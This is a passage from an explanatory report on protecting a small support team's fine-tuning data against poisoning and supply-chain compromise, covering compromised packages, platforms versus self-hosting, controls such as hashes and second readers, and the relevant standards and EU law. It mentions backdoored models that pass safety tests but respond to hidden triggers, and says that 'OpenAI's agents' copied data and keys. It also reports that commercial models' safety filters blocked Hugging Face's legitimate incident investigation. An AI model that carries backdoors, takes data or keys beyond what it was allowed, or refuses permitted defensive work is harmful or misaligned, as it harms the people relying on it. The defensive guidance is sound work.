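The method looks for common patterns, so it would miss a check that only a few projects perform, or one that a team does by hand before writing any code. The most-referenced model was one that Hugging Face made for testing software, which suggests that some of these uses are harmless. The study is good evidence that provenance checks are not routine in public code, but it can't establish that nobody does them.

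### Compromised software packages

A training program depends on packages, pieces of software that other people write and update. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects and found that they relied on a total of 11,508 packages. No small team could read them all, and one compromised package can be enough for an attacker to steal everything on a machine.

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program call models from many different companies. Early in 2026, attackers compromised a component that its developers used to build the library, then published a release that stole cloud passwords and other keys from the computers that ran it. The attack didn't require a mistake in the developers' own code.

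LiteLLM doesn't train models, but a team could easily use it in the work around training. If the support team wrote a script that used a model to polish its old tickets, the script might run LiteLLM on the same computer that held the tickets and the key to the fine-tuning platform. A thief who took that key might be able to download the training file or start a fine-tuning job with a different one. A hosted platform would not have prevented this, because the theft would have happened on the team's own computer.

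### Whether anyone has poisoned a company's fine-tuning data

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of somebody poisoning a company's fine-tuning data in production. OpenAI's agents copied data and keys, the LiteLLM attackers stole keys, and the researchers who swapped models did so in their own accounts. The closest case is the sabotage by labellers that a respondent described to Grosse and colleagues, but the only evidence for it is that one anonymous answer. Other cases may exist, published or not.

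The lack of a confirmed case here is weak evidence that poisoning doesn't happen. For the public to hear of a case, somebody would have to notice the model behaving oddly, suspect the training data instead of an ordinary model error, and still have the file and records needed to trace the bad lines. The company would then have to admit what happened. When a thief takes customers' keys, the company has to warn those customers so that they can replace them, but a shop that finds 40 planted refund lines can correct the file, retrain the assistant and tell nobody.

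A simple calculation shows how much depends on these steps. Suppose that attackers have poisoned the data of 100 companies, and that each case has a 1% chance of becoming public. The chance that the public has heard of none of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

so silence would be unsurprising. If each case had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance of complete silence would be less than one in 30,000, and silence would be strong evidence that there had not been 100 cases. Nobody has measured the real figure.

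The lack of reported poisoning is not evidence of hidden attacks either. Poisoning may be rare, because most criminals have easier options. They can use a stolen key or customer list immediately, but a planted backdoor can be useful to them only after the team has trained and released the model.

### Outside platforms and a team's own servers

Published incidents make platforms look worse than a team's own machines, because researchers prefer large targets and large companies publish notices. If somebody broke into an online shop's own server, the shop might never find out, and no security company would write about it. These incidents are therefore weak evidence that a team would be safer training on its own machines.

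Trend Micro's *Silent Sabotage* reports finding 8,817 supposedly private stores of packaged software, run on people's own servers, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. About 70% also let strangers change the contents. In some cases, an intruder could have tampered with AI models used for surveillance in cities. The figures don't show what share of all such stores were exposed, because they leave out properly protected stores. Many of the 8,817 may also have had nothing to do with AI.

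Software for running models on one's own machines has flaws too. In a conference presentation, Wiz researchers Ben-Sasson and Riancho listed flaws their company had found in the hosted services Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, and in Ollama and NVIDIA Triton, which people can install themselves. Replicate could protect all its customers with one change, but every owner of a private server has to hear about a flaw and install the update.

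A large provider can also respond to an attack in ways that five support workers can't. Hugging Face brought in outside investigators and used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked the requests, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. A support team would be unlikely to have such a model ready or to have kept the records needed.

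The main argument against platforms is that one flaw can reach many customers. SC Media reported that 50,000 organisations stored models and datasets with Hugging Face in 2024. The shared risk matters less to a single team than it might seem, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 1,000 small companies each run their own server, with a 2% chance of a break-in each year. About 20 will have one in a typical year. If they all use a single platform instead, with a 0.5% yearly chance of a break-in that reaches every customer, most years will pass without any incident, but about once in 200 years a break-in will affect all 1,000.

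Each company in this example is four times safer on the platform. The rare disaster is a greater concern for a regulator or an insurer, who would have to deal with all 1,000 companies at once. The real probabilities are unknown, and a platform that attracted enough attackers could lose its safety advantage. Hugging Face had two break-ins in little more than two years, although neither is known to have exposed every customer's data. OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face because of what it might be storing, and would have had no reason to visit the support team's server.

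For a team without security expertise, an established platform is still probably the better place to keep training data safe from outsiders. Self-hosting makes more sense for an organisation, such as a hospital, that has its own security staff and could keep the machines off the internet. It would still have to get its base model and packages from outside, so it would face the same risks from malicious files and compromised updates. Neither arrangement would stop a contractor with permission to edit the training spreadsheet from tampering with it.

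## Organisational controls and the rules that call for them

A contractor who has permission to edit the training spreadsheet can get past most filters and any defence a platform has against intruders. Organisational controls address this gap by specifying who may change the data, who else must read it, and what must happen before a fine-tuning job can start. Few require knowledge of machine learning, so a support team can run most of them itself.

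### Deciding whether to fine-tune

The simplest control is not to fine-tune the model. If it writes good replies with the current returns policy in its prompt, there is no training file to tamper with, and no customer's details end up in the model's weights. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes a list of ten AI risks. Its entry *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* recommends keeping user-supplied information in a searchable database, which an organisation can correct without retraining the model.

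The support team's manager can try this in about a day by having the team write a prompt with the policy and twenty good replies, run 100 old tickets through it and mark the drafts. Training is worth considering only if the drafts fail in a way that training could fix, such as a tone that staff keep having to rewrite. If the drafts give the wrong number of days for returns, the team can correct the policy document instead. Somebody still has to keep that document current, and customers can still try to slip instructions to the model into their messages.

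### An owner for the data and a register of sources

A named data owner decides what goes into the training file and answers for it afterwards. This fixes the problem that practitioners described in interviews, where everybody assumed that somebody else had checked. The owner should be whoever knows the shop's policies best, and doesn't need to write code. But owners can make mistakes or tamper with the file themselves, so they shouldn't be able to start a fine-tuning job alone.

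ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines a similar role, the data custodian, who controls access to data and protects its integrity. It also defines the roles of developers, who create or adapt a model, and system operators, who put it to use. One organisation can hold several roles, and the five support workers would hold all three.

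The register of sources can be a single sheet with a row for each batch of data, giving its origin, the export date, who wrote the replies, and which people or tools edited them. The support team's register might list 6,200 tickets answered by staff, 3,200 answered by the night-shift contractor and 600 rewritten by an AI model. If the contractor turned out to have sabotaged replies, the team could remove those 3,200 tickets and retrain on the rest.

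Such records are useful because, as ETSI notes, "discovery of poisoned data is likely to occur after training (if at all)". NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) adds that organisations should document which data has no known origin. A register entry without a known origin is therefore still useful, provided that somebody marks the origin as unknown. The first register takes about two hours to compile. It contains only what people enter, so a dishonest contractor's batch would look like any other.

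### A locked file, a second reader and a check before upload

Once the data is clean, the owner saves it where nobody can edit it and records its hash. Any later edit creates a new version with a new hash. This prevents someone from swapping the file between approval and upload. The owner should also send the hash to the second reader, because an intruder could otherwise hide a swap by changing both the file and the recorded hash.

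The NSA guidance describes a stronger version of the hash check, in which an organisation keeps its data in a signed database that only accepts additions and verifies the database's certificate before every training run. If the certificate fails, the organisation should "abort the training" and search the database for changes. Five support workers don't need a signed database, but they can follow the same rule and stop training whenever two hashes differ. The hash takes minutes to compute, but it doesn't detect mistakes that were already in the file when it was first hashed.

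A second person's approval is meant to catch what the owner missed or added. The reviewer matches the ticket numbers with the original export, checks the lines that searches flagged and reads 300 random tickets, which takes about four hours. A reviewer who shares the owner's misunderstanding of the policy will miss the same mistakes, and a busy one may approve the file without reading it.

The team can enforce the approval without a script by giving only the reader the password for the fine-tuning platform and not letting the reader edit the file. The owner can then change the data but not start a job. This costs almost nothing, but it would fail if the two worked together. The team also needs a deputy for holidays and a rule for emergencies, such as a written exception with a deadline for the skipped check.

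### Approved platforms and base models

Without a limit on platforms, anybody on the team can open a free account and paste in tickets, which the provider's terms may allow it to train on. The manager can keep a list of one reviewed platform and one or two base models, with the maker and exact version of each model. Reviewing the platform takes about four hours and is worth repeating every year.

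The list should exclude adapters and tuned models from strangers. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* warns that model cards, the descriptions people publish with their models, "offer no guarantees on the origin of the model". It describes an attacker who tunes a popular model for insurance work so that it scores well on safety tests but responds to hidden triggers. Under the ETSI standard, an operator that uses a poorly documented model has to justify the choice in writing, and anyone who uses a released model has to repeat its evaluations.

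A model on the approved list may still contain a backdoor that its reputable maker has missed. A colleague with a company card can also buy AI services that aren't on the list, so the manager should check the card statements for these purchases.

### Tests, rollback and logs

Before release, the team gives the base and tuned models the same questions. Fifty could be answerable from the current returns policy, 100 could be harmful requests, and another set could try to extract customers' details. Comparing the answers can reveal a loss of safety that inspecting the training file would not, but it will miss a backdoor unless a question happens to contain the trigger. The team should set its pass marks before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the model scores. The first round takes about four hours, and later rounds take less because the team can reuse the questions.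 NIST advises organisations to repeat tests whenever they retrain a model or add a new data source.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. The team keeps the previous model's identifier and training file, and makes sure somebody can switch the chat software back. The team also needs a fallback that doesn't use a tuned model, such as sending every chat to staff, because earlier tuned versions may have learned from the same bad data and a provider can retire the base model they were built on. A practice run takes 15 minutes. Rollback limits the damage, but the shop may still have to honour refunds the assistant has promised.

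The job log records the file's hash, the base model, the settings, the two people involved and the resulting model's identifier. A separate log records what the assistant told customers. The NSA guidance suggests that gradual changes in a model's performance usually come from changing data, while abrupt ones are more likely to come from an attack. A backdoor that responds to one order code might hardly change the model's average performance, so the owner should also count refunds by order code, perhaps spending half an hour a week on it.

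Teams can find a problem in the logs only after it has reached customers. Logs also contain personal data, so they need an expiry date. Any conversations added to the next training file need their own row in the register.

### A platform review for non-specialists

A support worker can review a platform in an afternoon by looking for written answers to the questions in this table. An answer from a salesperson or a badge on a website isn't enough.

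| Question | Evidence to accept | Contract term to seek |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the platform keep training files, intermediate models and job logs? | A stated period for each | Retention for no more than 30 days after the job, except for models in use |
| May it train its own models on the data? | A clause that covers the fine-tuning service by name | No training use without opt-in, including use of anonymised data |
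| What does deletion remove? | A description that covers copies, backups and tuned models | Deletion on request, with written confirmation |
| When does it tell customers about a break-in? | A stated number of hours or days | Notice within 48 hours, with the affected files and keys |
| Which other companies receive the data? | A current list of subcontractors | The same duties for subcontractors, and notice before the platform adds one |
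| Who has checked its security? | A recent auditor's report that covers the fine-tuning service | A new report every year |
| What does it check in the file and the tuned model? | Documentation that describes each check | Reasons for a rejection, and notice when checks change |
| Which base model will it train? | The maker's name and an exact version | No change of version without consent |

A non-specialist needs only a few pages of an auditor's report. The reader should check which period and services the report covers and whether the auditor found any failures. Many SOC 2 reports also list the controls that the platform expects its customers to operate, which the team can use as a to-do list.

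Some of these terms may already be required by law. Where EU data-protection law applies, a contract with a company that processes personal data for a customer must cover deletion, subcontractors and help with breaches. The customer generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to report it to the regulator, so a notice from the company that doesn't identify the affected files is of limited use.

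A team of five can't expect to negotiate much with vendors. Even large customers meet resistance, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026), which reports a discussion among 12 participants from six US government agencies. Some vendors gave the agencies only partial lists of the components in their software, or said they couldn't provide a list. One participant had made progress by using the agency's size, which the support team can't do.

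A small team should therefore use the review to choose between platforms. It should reject any that trains on customers' files by default or refuses to delete a tuned model, but it can accept a weaker answer about audits if the file contains nothing sensitive. Terms also change, so the team should save a dated copy and compare it with the current version before each job. For example, OWASP describes an operator that starts using customers' data for training unless they opt out.

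### The example team's first job

The times in this table are rough estimates for a file of 10,000 tickets.

| Control | Who does it | First job | Later jobs | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of an untuned model | Manager | 8 hours | When a better model appears | First |
| Named data owner | Manager appoints one | 30 minutes | None | Next |
| Register of sources | Owner | 2 hours | 30 minutes | Next |
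| Locked and hashed file | Owner | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | Next |
| Second person's approval | Reader | 4 hours | 4 hours | First |
| Enforced check before upload | Reader, who has the only password | 30 minutes | None | First |
| Approved platform and base models | Manager | 4 hours | Yearly review | Next |
| Tests against the base model | Any support worker | 4 hours | 2 hours | First |
| Rollback | Whoever runs the chat software | 1 hour | 15 minutes | First |
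| Logs | Owner | 1 hour | 30 minutes a week | Next |

The full set of controls takes about 25 hours for the first job and about seven for each later one, not counting the weekly log review. If the trial shows that the team needs to train, the other four controls marked "first" take nine and a half hours. They come first because each stops a bad job or limits its damage, while the register and logs mainly help the team work out what went wrong.

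Suppose the untuned model's drafts are accurate but stiff, and the team decides to fine-tune it. The owner exports the tickets with their numbers and keeps an untouched copy. The team searches the tickets and finds the leaked card number and most of the replies that quote the old returns policy. The second reader finds 40 lines that share an order code and have ticket numbers that don't exist in the help-desk system. The team removes those lines and looks into who could edit the spreadsheet.

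The reader checks the hash and starts the job. The tuned model gets two of the 50 policy questions wrong, both about gifts, because the search for "30 days" had missed some old replies that used "a month". The team corrects those replies and trains again.

If a contractor had instead altered a few replies inside the help-desk system, the second reader would probably have missed them. The team's best chance of noticing would be the weekly count of refunds, and the register would show which 3,200 replies to reread.

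### What the official texts ask for

Four official or industry texts recommend most of these controls, but none binds an ordinary online shop. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced its joint guidance with the NSA in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), which "encouraged" defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. NIST describes its profile as "not a checklist to follow" and expects organisations to adapt it. In the ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, but the requirements bind only organisations that adopt the standard or agree to it in a contract.

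| Text | Training data | Models and suppliers | Release and afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners, May 2025 | Clean the data "prior to each and every training, fine-tuning"; sign every revision | Consider requiring certificates that data and models are free from known compromised data | Monitor inputs and outputs |
| NIST profile, July 2024 | "Analyze data for signs of data poisoning, bias, homogeneity, and tampering" (high priority) | Verify and scan acquired models and adapters (high priority) | Retest after retraining (high priority); archive each release (low priority) |
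| OWASP entries, 2025 | "Use data version control"; track where data came from | "Only use models from verifiable sources"; review suppliers' terms | Test with simulated attacks |
| ETSI standard, December 2025 | Organisations "shall apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs" | They "shall undertake a due diligence assessment" of outside providers | Operators shall keep logs and should be able to restore "a known good state" |

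The texts largely agree on checking data and suppliers. They give less weight to rollback: the ETSI standard only recommends it, and the NIST profile gives low priority to archiving the files it depends on. These priorities may suit a large company with engineers who can diagnose a fault. A team of five probably can't work out quickly why its assistant is malfunctioning, so being able to switch it off is worth more.

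Some of the advice also conflicts with later experiments. The NSA guidance suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model forgets them, but Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed about as many planted examples in a large file as in a small one. Adding correct tickets should still help against honest mistakes such as the old returns policy.

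ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It includes controls for data quality and provenance and for dividing duties with suppliers and customers. Outside auditors can certify organisations against it. A certificate is evidence that a company runs such a management process, but not that anybody read a particular training file. Certification is probably too expensive for the support team, though a platform's certificate is useful in a review.

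More specific US guidance is still being drafted. NIST (2026) published a draft outline of security controls for using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as a model that screens job applicants. It assumes that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and a standard set of more general controls, which the support team lacks. A volume on adapting generative AI is due later. In October 2026, the project's page, now titled NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the January outline as its latest text on controls. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) also proposes revising the framework behind the 2024 profile.

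### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act (2024) regulates training data directly, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires their training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Their providers must also document where the data came from.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. The dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't plan on a further delay.

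A returns assistant doesn't appear to fall into any of these areas. Since 2 August 2026, the shop has had to tell customers that they are talking to an AI system. It must also take measures to support AI literacy among its staff, a duty that legislators reworded this year, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Neither duty requires anyone to check the training files.

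The shop's position would change if it tuned the same base model to rank job applicants. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that an organisation takes on a provider's duties if it substantially modifies or repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use. The ETSI standard also warns operators that they can become providers under the Act if they change a system. The shop could then have to meet Article 10 even though another company made the model.

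Separate rules cover the makers of general-purpose models, but ordinary fine-tuning is far too small to trigger them. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model generally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that threshold is equivalent to training on about 5 trillion. Three epochs on 10,000 tickets of 300 tokens each come to 9 million tokens, about two millionths of the threshold.

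According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already in use before the deadline comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that releases a recruitment model in November 2027 and fine-tunes it again a year later would have to decide whether the new training counts as a significant design change. If it doesn't, the company could keep adding unchecked data to the model without having to follow the Act's data rules.

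### Whether the controls work

None of the four texts reports a trial comparing teams with and without these controls, or counts how many organisations use them. The study of public code by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that few projects check where their models come from, but it provides little evidence about private teams. The evidence for the controls therefore varies in kind, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

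Hash checks don't need experimental evidence, because a mismatch proves that the file changed. Comparing ticket numbers with an export doesn't need it either. There is some experimental support for testing the fine-tuned model against the base model, and for audits that combine the training file with questions to the model, but both methods miss many attacks. The evidence for assigning owners, keeping registers and using second readers is mostly analogy with software security.

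The analogy is encouraging but loose. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar et al., 2026) summarises a day of discussion among ten practitioners from eight organisations. They considered two-person review and records of origin hard to scale but still the foundation of many security efforts. These are experienced people's opinions, and nobody measured how many attacks the reviews had stopped.

Software reviewers also have the advantage of usually seeing a small change to already reviewed code, while a second reader may get 10,000 new tickets at once. Even so, participants said that a malicious change can look like an honest mistake. The XZ Utils attack, discovered in 2024, shows another limit. Hamer and colleagues recount how attackers spent years gaining the trust of the maintainer of this widely used program before inserting a backdoor. A second reader might give the same benefit of the doubt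 to a contractor who had worked well for two years.

Cost is the most common practical objection. At $40 an hour, the first job's 25 hours cost about $1,000. If a planted refund code could cost the shop $20,000, the controls would pay for themselves only if they had at least a 5% chance of preventing that loss, and nobody knows whether the risk is that high. The controls are easier to justify for catching ordinary mistakes. If the old returns policy leads the assistant to accept ten late returns a week at $25 each, catching the error saves $1,000 in four weeks. A shorter list of controls would be reasonable for a one-off internal tool that sorts contracts.

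Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because a second reader who signs without reading leaves the same record as a careful one. Hamer and colleagues report that participants at earlier industry meetings had called some security requirements "mere checkmarks" that companies met with the minimum effort. One participant in the 2025 discussion compared this to a clean kitchen that still produces dangerous food.

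The support team could test its reader by planting mistakes. The owner adds ten known errors to the review copy, but not to the training file, and counts how many the reader finds. Finding eight would suggest a good reader, although with so few errors the reader's true detection rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. Finding none would be clear evidence that the reader's approval is worthless.

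People also bypass controls that slow them down. Rahman and colleagues report that developers are more likely to adopt security practices that fit into their existing work. For the support team, this could mean a register that is already half filled in and a reader who promises an answer within a day. Each month, the manager can count the jobs that bypassed the process by checking which jobs on the platform's list are missing from the job log. This check can't find jobs run on a private account.

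### Whether platforms should carry the duty

Many of these difficulties would disappear if platforms enforced safe defaults, and there is a strong case for doing so. A participant in the discussion among US agencies said it isn't feasible to expect employees to become cybersecurity experts. Official texts tend to support this view. ETSI's legal notice directs its standard "solely to professionals" with appropriate experience, which excludes the people in the example team. Practitioners at the industry summit wanted large companies such as Google or GitHub to publish vetted collections of software so that smaller teams wouldn't have to evaluate everything themselves. Platforms could also publish vetted collections of base models.

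Even with stricter screening, a platform couldn't judge whether the shop's answers are true or its tickets genuine. Stricter screening would also cause more of the unexplained rejections that customers already complain about and require platforms to examine private data more closely. A company that imposed it alone might lose customers to less demanding competitors. The NSA guidance places the duty to deal with poisoning on "those who train and fine-tune AI models", which could mean both the platform and its customer.

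NIST suggests an agreement that specifies which party is responsible for each practice. The fairest way to divide the responsibilities is by what information each side has. The platform should scan and identify its base models, report how much each job has changed a model's refusals, and warn about card numbers, because these tasks are the same for every customer. The customer should be responsible for whether the examples are true and where they came from. Each report should also list what the platform didn't check, or customers may take "passed" to mean that their data is sound.

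Defaults could also make the customer's own duties easier. By default, a platform could require a second account to approve every job, keep the previous model available for rollback and record the file's hash. It could do all of this without judging what a ticket means. A customer with one employee would need a way to switch off the second approval, but a team of five would have an enforced check without building one.
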